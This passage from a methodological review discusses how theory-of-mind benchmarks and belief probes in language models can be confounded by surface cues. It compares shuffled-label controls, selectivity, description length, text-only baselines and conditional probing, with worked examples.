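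| FANToM, conversations that people join and leave | To "Does this person know…?", answer yes if the name appears in the relevant excerpt | 85% |

Some of these rules are more worrying than others. The rules for ToMi answer questions about where the object is or was. Those questions never required reasoning about beliefs, so the rules are not evidence that ToMi's belief questions have a shortcut. The rule for FANToM is close to common sense, because people who took part in a conversation usually know what others said in it.

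Hi-ToM's hardest questions take the form "Where does Nathan think that Emma thinks that Jack thinks the beans are?" The rule for Hi-ToM ignores Emma and Jack and gives the location of the beans when Nathan left. This is often valid, because Nathan can't take later events into account, but it fails if Emma or Jack left before him and missed a move. The rule is right for 99% of questions with three or four levels of belief, so the inner characters can make a difference in very few of the dataset's stories.

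#### What models learn from such data

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Hi-ToM questions with one, two or three levels of belief, rewarding it for correct answers. Before training, when it reasoned step by step, the model got 66% of the one-level questions and 34% of the four-level questions right, as one would expect if extra levels make a question harder. After training, its accuracy rose with the number of levels, from 73.3% at one level to 77.5% at two, 86.7% at three and 94.2% at four, even though it had never seen four-level questions in training. When they instead trained the model on four-level questions alone, its accuracy on one-level questions fell to 35%.

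An improved understanding of beliefs does not easily explain this reversal, because it should help with simple questions at least as much as with hard ones. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had exploited patterns in the templates. The rule about the outermost character is a plausible example, as it also works best for the most deeply nested questions, but neither study shows that the trained model followed it. On OpenToM, a dataset kept out of training, none of Sarangi and Salam's seven main training mixtures changed the score much. The untrained model scored 59.2% when it reasoned step by step, and the trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%.

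Zhong and colleagues saw a similar split when they trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on ExploreToM. Whether the smaller model trained on correct answers or by reinforcement learning, its accuracy on ExploreToM rose from 49.5% to at least 93%, while its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 38.5% to about 32%. The larger model showed the same pattern. They attribute the fall to shortcuts in the training data, but the training method can evidently also lower accuracy on other datasets. Training on answers from OpenToM, which had passed the audit, lowered accuracy on a third dataset from 67.5% to 56.8%, while reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised it slightly.

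These studies measure answers, but they are closer to probing than the work on "thinks" is, because their models were trained on the datasets' labels. A model that only answers questions cannot have learned that Nathan's departure determines nearly every answer in Hi-ToM, unless it was trained on the dataset earlier. A probe is always trained on its dataset's labels, so any regularity in those labels can affect what it learns. However, a linear probe can only combine what the fixed model already computes, whereas fine-tuning can change how the model processes a story. Whether someone left the room is probably easy to recover from the activations, but where the beans were when Nathan left may be harder.

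A model might also recognise the plot as a whole. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that these steps sometimes include remarks like "this is a classic example of a false belief test". The paper says such recognition could serve as a shortcut but is unlikely to explain the models' gains, since the models also improved on other kinds of theory-of-mind task. This argument is reasonable for the models' answers but less reassuring for probes. If the false-belief stories in a dataset resemble the classic test and the true-belief stories don't, a signal for "classic test" predicts the label, however the model performs on other tasks.

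### Order

Most stories relate events in the order they happened, so the last-mentioned state determines the oracle label in the BigToM stories that Zhu and colleagues print. In a dataset with only false-belief stories, the order of mention would also determine the protagonist label, because the protagonist would accept exactly the statements that name the earlier state. A probe that detects this order would score 100% on both labels. Adding an equal number of true-belief stories breaks the link between order and the protagonist label, but order still determines the oracle label.

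Steele and colleagues guard against two such strategies in models' answers. Recency means giving whichever option the text mentioned last. Copying means repeating the option the text mentions, which works when it mentions only one.

#### Recency

To measure the effect of recency, they randomised whether the painter Carol sees acts first or last, and called the difference in accuracy between the two cases the order gap. Qwen2.5-3B had an accuracy of 0.87 on these stories, but an order gap of 0.28.

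Suppose a model names the last colour in a fraction *r* of the stories and answers correctly in the rest. When the seen painter acts last, the model is always right. When she acts first, it is right in a fraction 1 − *r* of the stories. The order gap is therefore *r*, and if both orders are equally common, the average accuracy is 1 − *r*/2. An *r* of 0.28 gives an average of 0.86, almost exactly Qwen2.5-3B's score. Its figures are thus what we would see if it simply named the last colour in a bit more than a quarter of the stories.

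When the researchers put four worked examples in the prompt, the same model again averaged 0.87 accuracy, but this time the order made no difference, which the average alone would not have shown.

Other small models did worse. Steele and colleagues describe Pythia-2.8b as relying purely on recency, but its accuracy only halved when the seen painter acted first, whereas a model that always named the last colour would have dropped to zero. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and three models with about seven billion parameters solved the task in either order. Larger models could still be sensitive to order in other tasks. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.88 with one kind of story, but between 0.57 and 0.65 with stories about an object that changes place, where its order gap was 0.6 to 0.7.

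The location a passage mentions first can affect a model's answer, so a check for recency alone can miss an effect of mention order. In the Sean and Anna passages, which mention each location twice, Trott and colleagues varied the order of mention without changing the order of events, for instance by having Sean pick up a sweater from the basket before anyone moves the book there. GPT-3 leaned towards the original location when the passage mentioned that location first, while which location came last had no significant effect.

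#### Copying

The copying comparison used nested beliefs. For example, Ben thinks a cup is blue, Anna knows that it is red, and the model has to complete a sentence about what Anna thinks Ben thinks. A model with three billion parameters gave the right colour in 28% of these items. It tended to name the real colour, so it scored below the 50% expected from guessing between the two. In a variant that mentioned only one colour, it scored 94%. A researcher who had used only that variant might have concluded that the model could handle beliefs about beliefs.

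A probe can also succeed by something like copying. Probing data usually pairs a story with a statement, and if the false statements name things that the story never mentions, the probe only has to detect whether the statement's words occur in the story. BigToM avoids this problem because its stories describe both states. But they always describe them in the same order, so the order gap can't be calculated for probes trained and tested on them. With stories in both orders, the gap would be the difference between the probe's scores on held-out stories of each order, just as it is for a model's answers.

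## Control tasks and selectivity: what shuffled labels can and cannot rule out

Researchers often defend a belief probe by retraining it on meaningless labels and showing that it fails. This control comes from research on grammar, where each word was given a meaningless label, so a probe could learn the label and apply it when the word appeared in a new sentence. The belief experiments that borrowed the control did not tie labels to anything that recurs, so the probe's failure shows much less.

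### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". They trained their probes on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, for almost 40,000 sentences.

To build the control task, they assigned each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. If "dog" got the tag for an adjective, every "dog" in the training and test sentences counted as an adjective. They then trained a new probe of the same design on these tags and tested it on new sentences. Because the tags had nothing to do with grammar, the probe could get them right only by recognising each word and remembering its tag.

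Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with the large hidden layer is much better at memorising. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, since memorised words could account for more of it. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced the probe's accuracy and made it far more selective. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, did not reliably improve selectivity. Even the linear probe learned 71.2% of the arbitrary tags, so linear probes can memorise too.

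This control measures how easily a probe can use one cue, the word's identity. This matters when probing for grammar because many words nearly always have the same part of speech. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from word identities being easier to recover there, rather than from a better representation of grammar. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) also assigns each word one random tag to estimate how much of a probe's performance could come from memorising words.

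Low selectivity does not show that a property is missing. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two properties that depend on sentence structure, including the distance between grammatically linked words. Word identity was easier to recover than either property. Selectivity for both still rose steadily as the language model trained.

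### Shuffled belief labels

Bortoletto and colleagues cited this method when they probed for beliefs in BigToM stories. They worried that their largest probes, with 16,385 parameters, might fit irrelevant patterns. When they randomly permuted the protagonist labels and retrained the probes, accuracy fell to chance. The Llama-2 probes generally counted as selective because they did much better than chance on the real labels. The Pythia probes were too inaccurate on those labels to qualify. The researchers concluded that the models' belief representations are structured, "not mere by-products of spurious correlations".

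That conclusion does not follow, as the toy dataset about Ravi's keys shows. Suppose 500 of its 1,000 stories end with "does not see" and are labeled "true", while the other 500 lack the phrase and are labeled "false". A probe that detects only the phrase scores 100%. Shuffling assigns the 500 "true" labels at random, so about 250 go to stories with the phrase and 250 to stories without it. The phrase no longer predicts the label, and a probe retrained on the shuffled labels scores 50%. The probe's selectivity is therefore 50 points, the most that any probe can reach here, and a probe that detected what Ravi believes would have the same scores.

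Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the belief and to every cue. The drop to chance therefore shows that the real labels correlated with something in the activations, but it doesn't identify what. The probe that tells believed colours from real ones in Steele and colleagues' texts also passed a shuffled-label check, though the words just before each colour would be enough to explain its perfect score.

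Other researchers have drawn the same inference. *CARD* (Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling, 2026) probed vision-language models, which process images as well as text, for what a character in a simple grid world has seen. In three models, probes for belief, intention and knowledge scored between 91.6% and 100% on the real labels and between 47.4% and 52.0% on shuffled ones. The paper concludes from this that the probes "are not exploiting superficial structure". A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), makes the inference a general rule, reading high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". It describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, but doesn't mention that each word keeps the same label wherever it appears.

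*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that a probe can beat a shuffled-label control without ruling out a simpler explanation. In all five models it tested, the probes beat this control, which stayed near chance. In only three of the five, it reports, did they also beat a control based on the words of the scenario across most layers.

### Chance accuracy on unseen stories

A shuffled-label control usually cannot rule out memorisation either, although Hewitt and Liang designed theirs to measure it. A probe cannot learn the shuffled label of a story it has never seen.

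Hewitt and Liang note that the best possible score on their control depends on how many of the test words also occur in training. For two equally common labels, the corresponding limit is

ceiling = q + (1 − q)/2,

where *q* is the fraction of test items whose random label a probe could have learned during training. The probe can get all of those right and half of the rest. For words, *q* is close to 1, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. For labels shuffled story by story, *q* is 0 and the ceiling is 50%. A probe that had memorised every training story would reach 50%, and so would a coin.

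Bortoletto and colleagues took the chance-level scores to mean that high-dimensional probes "cannot learn random label mappings". Testing that claim requires measuring accuracy on the training stories rather than the held-out ones, and the result would probably contradict it. An activation in Llama-2-70B has 8,192 numbers, while BigToM's 200 templates give at most 800 examples of the four kinds in the label table, so some linear boundary will almost always fit any labelling.

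When the control is certain to score 50%, selectivity is the real accuracy minus 50 points, so it adds no information. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) has the same problem with multiple-choice questions about images. It gave each question a random answer from A to D and described this as a control in the style of Hewitt and Liang, but learning one question's random answer could not help predict another's. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, the tasks about short word sequences used test sequences that never occurred in training. The control was scored with a measure that drops below zero when predictions are worse than always guessing the average, and its score was always negative. Subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real probe's score.

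The letter-counting study, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, avoids the problem by omitting the control, on the grounds that memorisation could not have helped with new test words. Hewitt and Liang contrasted their method with an earlier experiment that gave every example its own random label, and stressed that their own labels had a strong structure, though not a linguistic one. The belief experiments are closer to that earlier experiment than to Hewitt and Liang's method.

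In BigToM, memorising templates could not have raised the score. Each template gives two examples with the protagonist label "true" and two with the label "false", so knowing that a story is about Noor and her milk pitcher doesn't help predict the label. The main concern is a cue that works across templates, which the shuffled labels do not test for.

The shuffled-label control is still useful for detecting luck and scoring mistakes. Suppose a researcher trains 1,000 probes, tests each on 200 stories and reports the best. If every probe's answers were independent coin flips, the best probe would still score about 61%. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels shows how high a lucky score can be. In the grid-world study, the best single probe on shuffled labels reached 56.0%, while the lowest average on real labels was 91.6%, so luck can't explain the difference.

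### Probes with fewer inputs

As a second control, Bortoletto and colleagues trained probes on only the top 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components of the activations, the directions in which activations vary most across the dataset. A small number of components was generally enough to recover most of the original accuracy. They took this as further evidence against spurious patterns and as a sign that the belief representations occupy a small part of the activation space.

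This is better evidence about memorisation than the shuffled labels are. A probe with 100 inputs can store far less detail about individual stories than one with 8,192. Using the same number of components for every model also makes the probes the same size, so probe size can't explain any remaining difference between a small model and a large one.

It does little about confounds, however, because principal components tend to preserve the patterns that run through a whole dataset. Suppose a cue is present in a fraction *p* of the examples, and that it moves the activation a distance *a* one way when present and the same distance the other way when absent. The variance it adds along that direction is

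4p(1 − p)a².

A cue that splits the dataset in half adds *a*² to the variance, while one that appears in 1% of examples adds about 0.04*a*², or 25 times less. Keeping only the top components therefore removes features found in only a few stories first. In BigToM, whether the character sees the change and whether the statement names the new state each split the examples in half, so both cues are likely to remain. The researchers also repeated the shuffled-label control with 100 and 1,000 components. Accuracy stayed at chance, as it would have with any number of components.

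### Labels tied to something that recurs

A control for stories can measure memorisation if the random labels belong to something that appears in both training and test stories. For example, a researcher could toss a coin for each character's name and give every story about Ravi the same label. If his stories appear in both sets, a probe can succeed by recognising Ravi. Scenarios can be labelled the same way, as long as different versions of each scenario fall on both sides of the split. A high score would be a warning in any dataset where some names or scenarios have more "true" labels than others. It would also be a reason to keep all the stories about one character on the same side of the split in the real experiment.

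A control can test for a confound only if it preserves the link between the suspected cue and the label. One way to do this is to shuffle labels only among stories that share the cue. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a control that preserves the link between position and label. It trained probes on networks that read sequences of symbols, with a label at every position, and shuffled whole runs of labels between sequences. Each label kept its original position, so position predicted the label as well as before. In a bracket-matching task, position alone predicts the label 24.23% of the time. The control probes averaged between 24.15% and 24.32%, and the real probes reached 100%, so position explains very little of their success.

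For Ravi's keys, the researcher would shuffle labels separately among the stories that contain "does not see" and among those that do not. In the original toy dataset this changes nothing, because all the labels within each group are the same. The control scores 100%, selectivity is zero, and the researcher learns that the dataset can't separate the phrase from the belief. If the phrase and the belief disagree in 5% of the stories, the two ways of shuffling give these results:

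| How the labels are shuffled | Accuracy on the control | Selectivity if the probe detects only the phrase | Selectivity if it detects the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across all stories | 50% | 45 points | 50 points |
| Only among stories alike in the phrase | 95% | 0 points | 5 points |

Both probes have high selectivity under the ordinary shuffle. Under the restricted shuffle, the phrase detector has none, and the belief detector's selectivity comes only from stories where the phrase points to the wrong label.

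#### A probe for the cue

A more direct method is to train a second probe on the cue itself and see how well its output predicts the belief label. BigToM needs two such probes, one for whether the character sees the change and one for whether the statement names the new state. Neither predicts the protagonist label alone, but multiplying their outputs does. If they are right with probabilities *a* and *b*, and their errors are independent, the product is right when both are right or both are wrong:

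accuracy of the product = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

The second cue is the same as the oracle label, which Zhu and colleagues' best probe on Mistral-7B predicted correctly 97.8% of the time. Their best probe for the protagonist label scored 78.3%. With *b* = 0.978, the product of the two cue probes would match that score if *a* were only about 0.80. A probe could well do better than 80% on the first cue, since the final sentence of the false-belief stories contains an explicit "does not". Two crude cue probes, multiplied outside the model, would then beat the best belief probe. A belief probe that clearly beat the product would be more interesting, because the activations would then hold the combination more clearly than the separate cues.

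Another useful comparison is with a label that combines two features arbitrarily. For instance, an example could be "true" if the protagonist is a woman and the statement names the new state, or if the protagonist is a man and the statement names the old one. This label has the same mathematical form as the protagonist label but has nothing to do with belief. If a linear probe predicted both labels equally well, the activations would seem to mix features indiscriminately, and success on the protagonist label would be weak evidence that the model represents beliefs.

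Majumdar and colleagues also tested a suspected cue directly. Some of their captions for false-belief scenes had an extra clause about what the character could not see. When they retrained the probes with only this clause to go on, accuracy was near chance, which is much better evidence against the cue than the shuffled labels were. In another version, they removed both the clause and the difference between the character's partial view and a full view of the scene, and accuracy stayed within two points of the original. This rules out both cues, but they say it leaves the probe with only the contrast between the true and false captions, and the wording of those captions might be enough to produce the score.

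### Whether a probe should be simple

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea behind selectivity, that a good probe should be bad at learning arbitrary labels. They see probing as a way to estimate how much information an activation *h* holds about a label *Z*. Any probe gives a lower limit,

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − H_q(Z | h),

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, equal to one bit for two equally common labels, and *H_q*(*Z* | *h*) is the probe's average cross-entropy loss in bits. A better probe has a lower loss and so gives a closer estimate. A researcher who deliberately picks a weak probe underestimates the information. On this view one should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex, and the question of whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task is a false dichotomy.

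They also criticise the control task. The best possible "probe" for it is a look-up table with no learned parameters, which returns the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memory is part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues are right about the amount of information, but for beliefs we already know that amount, because the activations preserve the story and the story determines the label. They accept that simple probes may still reveal whether the information is in a form that later parts of the model could easily use.

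BigToM gives a further reason to prefer a linear probe, since a probe with a hidden layer can multiply the two cues itself. If the activations encoded both cues but not their combination, such a probe could still score 100% on the protagonist label and 50% on shuffled labels. Its selectivity would be perfect even though the probe had combined the cues. Hewitt and Liang suspected something similar in their own results. Their more flexible probe often mistook names such as "Environmental Systems Co." for plurals, perhaps because it combined separate signs of a plural and of a proper name. Pimentel and colleagues reply that complex probes make fewer errors overall. That is a good reason to use them for tagging text, but it doesn't show which part of a result comes from the language model.

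In place of random labels, they propose a control function *c*, which keeps only some chosen part of what the activation contains, such as the identity of the word. The gain is the information that remains after subtracting what this part provides:

gain = I(Z; h) − I(Z; c(h)) = H(Z | c(h)) − H(Z | h).

One study compared BERT, a 2018 language model, with fixed vectors for single words on part-of-speech tags in eleven languages. BERT's estimated gain over the fixed vectors was positive in only five languages, which suggests most of the information about these tags lies in the words themselves.

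For stories, *c* could be the presence of "does not see". If the phrase always matches the label, *H*(*Z* | *c*(*h*)) is zero and so is the gain, whatever the model represents. If the phrase fails to match the label in 5% of stories, the gain can be at most 0.29 bits, out of the label's one bit. In BigToM, if *c* is both cues together, the gain is zero for any probe, because the cues determine the protagonist label in every example.

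### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easily a probe can extract a property by combining the probe's accuracy with the effort needed to achieve it. In the paper's setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.0145 bits when *p* is 0.99.

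Bob doesn't have a trained probe to begin with, so the cost has to include it. In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any prediction. Both of them then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, *K* is the number of possible labels, and *pᵢ* is the probability given by a probe trained on the first *i* blocks. A pattern that a probe can learn from a few examples gives a short code. A second version, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly:

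L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σⱼ log₂ p(zⱼ | hⱼ)].

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the code length needed to describe how the weights changed, and the second is the average code length of the labels when the weights are drawn from β. A probe that memorises arbitrary labels makes the second term small but increases the first.

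Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's task. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the meaningless control tags. The online code took 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the control tags. Accuracy was higher on the control tags for eight of the ten probe designs, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Researchers can therefore use description length without first searching for a probe of the right size.

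For belief probes, description length measures how strong a pattern is, whatever the pattern consists of. Suppose that in the toy dataset of 1,000 stories, Alice sends 100 labels at one bit each, and the probe then gives every remaining label a probability of 0.99. The other 900 labels take about 13 bits, for a total of 113. Shuffled labels would take about 1,000 bits, because nothing predicts them. But a probe can reach 113 bits by using the phrase "does not see" just as well as by using Ravi's belief, and if the phrase is easier to learn, relying on it makes the code shorter.

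## Text-only baselines, with probes for intention and emotion as test cases

A text-only baseline measures how well the words of a dataset predict its labels. The researcher trains a second classifier on the same texts and labels, with the same train-test split, but without the language model's activations. In the toy dataset about Ravi's keys, a classifier that only counts words would score 100%, because "not" appears in exactly the stories labelled "true". The researcher would then know that a belief probe's perfect score on this dataset is no evidence about belief, which a control with shuffled labels would not reveal.

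*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) compares probes that sort the steps of a model's written reasoning by type with the better of two text-only classifiers that used the same labels, split and class balancing. The probes did better overall in all three models. For steps that break a problem into parts, however, the text-only classifier did slightly better, because such steps use stock expressions. An average over several labels can therefore hide a label for which the probe does no better than the text alone.

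### What each baseline can detect

The simplest baseline represents a text by its word counts. If *fᵥ* is the number of times the word *v* occurs, a linear classifier computes

score = b + Σᵥ wᵥ fᵥ,

so a word adds the same amount wherever it stands. This is enough to catch a telltale word like "unaware". But "Carol sees Anna but not Ben" and "Carol sees Ben but not Anna" have the same counts and must get the same score. Counting runs of two or three adjacent words, called n-grams, recovers short phrases such as "does not see". TF-IDF, a common variant, multiplies each count by log(*N*/*Nᵥ*), where *N* is the number of texts and *Nᵥ* is the number that contain the word. This gives rare words more weight but adds nothing about order.

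A word-count classifier learns nothing about words that are missing from its training texts. Averaged word embeddings partly fill this gap. An embedding is a vector *eᵥ* that a network has learned for a word, and words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. Averaging the vectors of a text's *T* words and applying a linear classifier gives

w · (1/T) Σᵥ fᵥ eᵥ = Σᵥ (fᵥ/T)(w · eᵥ).

This is still a weighted word count, but each word's weight now depends on its vector. A classifier trained on texts about "flaws" will tend to treat "defects" the same way, even if "defects" never appeared in those texts.

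A language model's own embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors before any attention takes place, gives the same kind of baseline when its vectors are averaged over the whole text. The vector at the last position represents only the last token. If every text ends with the same words, a baseline from that position is certain to fail, so beating it is meaningless.

Sentence-embedding models are separate networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector, so they can also register order and negation, but they can still be a weaker baseline than TF-IDF. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorts questions into six levels by the kind of thinking they demand. TF-IDF classified 73% of them correctly and sentence embeddings 62%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Using only sentence embeddings as the baseline would have overstated the probe's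 advantage by 11 points.

In other datasets, sentence embeddings do very well. Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, sorted 636 short sentences into seven states of mind, from "collapse" to "unity". A linear probe on one layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct identified the right state 61.5% of the time, while linear probes on four sentence-embedding models scored between 66.4% and 72.9%. Zhao treats all five networks as objects of study and uses TF-IDF as the baseline. But if the aim were to show that a chat model has a special grasp of people's states of mind, the sentence-embedding models would be a fair baseline too, and the chat model would fall 11 points short of the best one. (Probes with hidden layers narrowed the gap to about five points.)

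The last kind of baseline is an untrained model, with the same architecture but random weights. Even random attention mixes information from different words, so this baseline can pick up word order and combinations of cues that word counts miss. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) used it for networks that process recordings of brain activity. In 9 of 23 comparisons across four added tasks, probes on an untrained network did at least as well as probes on the trained one. One random network is not enough, because two random versions of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115, more than many of the gains from training.

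No baseline can show that a probe uses information that isn't in the text. A false-belief story determines what Sally thinks, so a careful human reader could match any belief probe from the text alone. Beating a baseline therefore rules out only the cues that the baseline could use.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares probes that detect responses telling users what they want to hear with a TF-IDF classifier that receives only the response. The measure is AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For Gemma-3-12B's responses, TF-IDF reached 0.91 to 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. For Llama-3.1-8B's, it was 0.03 to 0.08 below, and the paper concludes that the activations hold some information "beyond what is present in the text". But activations can't hold more information than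 the text they come from. The probes could have done better because activations make word order easier to use, or because they reflect the user's message as well as the response, if the model processed both.

### The margin, and why subtraction can mislead

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, sums up the comparison in one number:

margin = accuracy of the best probe − accuracy of the strongest baseline.

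The probes predicted how small language models would handle factual questions. Each probe had four text-only baselines, scored on the same splits: TF-IDF, a set of numerical features of the question, those features plus its topic, and all of these plus an annotator's rating of its expected difficulty. A probe for whether a question concerned events after the model's training data scored 98.2% on Qwen3-1.7B. Most such questions mention a year, and text features alone reached 95.2%, 3.0 points below the probe.

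For questions that the model either got wrong or declined to answer, another probe predicted which it would do, with a margin of 7.4 points. Kazei looked for the words that the probe's direction made more likely. The top ten were all versions of "as", because nearly all the refusals begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The probe had apparently detected the opening words that the model was about to produce. A positive margin means that the activations make a label easier to predict than the baselines do, but finding out why takes further work.

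The margin also slightly favours the probe, because the researcher picks the best of many layers but the best of only a few baselines. If 29 layers and four baselines were all equally good and their scores differed only by independent errors, the best layer would beat the best baseline by about one standard error. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real bias is smaller, but Kazei warns against trusting margins within a couple of points of zero. Choosing the layer on the training data and testing it once avoids this bias.

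Subtracting the baseline can also make a probe look worse than it is. Suppose that the phrase "does not see" matches the belief in 95% of stories, and that some direction in the activations gives the right belief in the other 5% and is zero everywhere else. A probe on this direction would be right in those 5% and guess on the rest, for a score of 52.5%. The phrase alone scores 95%, so the margin is −42.5 points, even though the direction gives the right belief in every story where the phrase fails.

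Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a remedy. If *B* is the baseline's input and *h* the activation, the ordinary margin and their alternative are

ordinary margin = Perf(h) − Perf(B),
conditional margin = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where Perf is the probe's performance, [*B*; *h*] is the two vectors joined end to end, and the zeros are a placeholder for the missing activation. In the example, a probe with both inputs can use the phrase by default and let the activation overrule it, which gives 100%. The conditional margin is 5 points, exactly the share of stories that the phrase gets wrong.

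When performance is measured by cross-entropy, the conditional margin estimates how many bits about the label a given type of probe can extract from the activation when it already has *B*. Hewitt and colleagues used it to answer a question from Hewitt and Liang's work on grammar, whether word identity explained why ELMo's first layer seemed better than its second. For coarse parts of speech, the ordinary margins were 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The conditional margins were 0.22 and 0.20, so the difference between layers halved. They also point out that the information gain proposed by Pimentel and colleagues is in practice an ordinary margin, because it comes from training two separate probes and subtracting one result from the other.

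### Recognition or evaluation

Intentions suit this kind of test because people can express the same wish in many ways. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, wrote 120 messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. Half of the senders want recognition and open with a line like "I'm proud of this one". The others want evaluation and say, for instance, that they would rather hear about the flaws now. In both versions, the sender then ends by presenting the birdhouse and saying that it works, in exactly the same words.

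Each intention has eight phrasings. Kwon trained a probe on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on the eighth, holding out each pair in turn. The probe used the activation just before the model's reply. A TF-IDF classifier scored 48% on the same splits. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the probe scored 74% at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. Probes on five other models also reached 100%.

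For comparison, Kwon made a deliberately leaked version, in which the two intentions had distinctive wordings and no phrasing was held out. The probe scored 100% on this version at every layer, including layer 6. Kwon argues that a surface cue would be available from the start, as in the leaked version, whereas a signal that grows with depth is one the model computes.

The identical endings support this argument less than they seem to. Kwon correctly reasons that the probe can't be using the surface of the text at the probed position, since that text is the same for both intentions. But the probe depends on information about earlier words, which attention brings to the last position. In the leaked version, the last activation already reflects the opening line well enough for a perfect score by layer 6.

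The argument therefore depends on the held-out phrasings, and they are enough to rule out reliance on individual words. A probe that relied on "flaws" or "proud" would gain little from those words on a new phrasing, as the 48% for TF-IDF confirms. The probe also scored 100% on Kwon's other split, which held out objects such as the birdhouse, but that result does not rule out reliance on individual words, because the probe had seen all the phrasings in training.

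There are only 16 phrasings in all. If a probe tends to classify messages with the same phrasing all correctly or all incorrectly, the test is closer to 16 trials than to 120. The standard deviation of the score from random guessing would then be 12.5 points instead of 4.6. The 100% at layer 24 would still be four standard deviations above chance, but the 74% at layer 6 would be only about two above it.

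Different phrasings can also share a meaning. One sender might mention flaws, another weak spots and a third what needs fixing. Averaged embeddings could link these, and a sentence-embedding model could do it better, but Kwon used sentence embeddings only to score the models' replies, not as a baseline for the probe. The rise from layer 6 to layer 24 doesn't show that the probe detects more than sentence meaning, because a model may also need several layers to put that meaning together. If a sentence-embedding baseline came close to 100%, the natural conclusion would be that the model registers requests for criticism. The sender states these requests outright, so the model can register them without inferring anything about a mind.

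Because the probe uses the activation just before the reply, it might also detect what the model is about to say, as Kazei's refusal probe did. The replies make it unlikely that the probe detects only whether the model will offer feedback. Qwen2.5-3B offered feedback to 35% of the senders who wanted only recognition, and the two Qwen models tested on this point offered it to 77% and 80% of those who wanted evaluation. Such a probe would therefore identify the intention 71% to 73% of the time.

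### Requests, context and warmth

Kwon tested several other explanations with new sets of messages. In the original set, senders who want evaluation tend to give an instruction ("be blunt"), while those who want recognition do not, so the probe might only be detecting instructions. In a second set, both kinds of sender make an explicit request, such as asking the reader to celebrate the birdhouse without giving notes. In a third, no sender says what they want. Some mention that the object is a birthday present for their mother, which suggests they want appreciation, and others mention that it is going into a portfolio, which suggests they want scrutiny. Two more sets cover different intentions.

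| What the probe distinguishes | How the message conveys it | Word counts | Probe | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition or evaluation | stated | 46–48% | 100% | 6 |
| Recognition or evaluation | explicit request in both cases | 69% | 96–100% | 4 |
| Recognition or evaluation | implied by context | 65% | 87–95% | 6 |
| Support or help with a difficulty | implied by context | 57% | 71–86% | 6 |
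| Venting or solving a problem | stated | 79% | 97–100% | 2 |

The probe beats word counts in every row, but its margin shrinks from more than 50 points in the first row to about 20 in the last. Requests for celebration and for criticism inevitably use different words. As Kwon remarks, nobody can ask to vent without using the vocabulary of venting, so some intentions can't be expressed without verbal cues.

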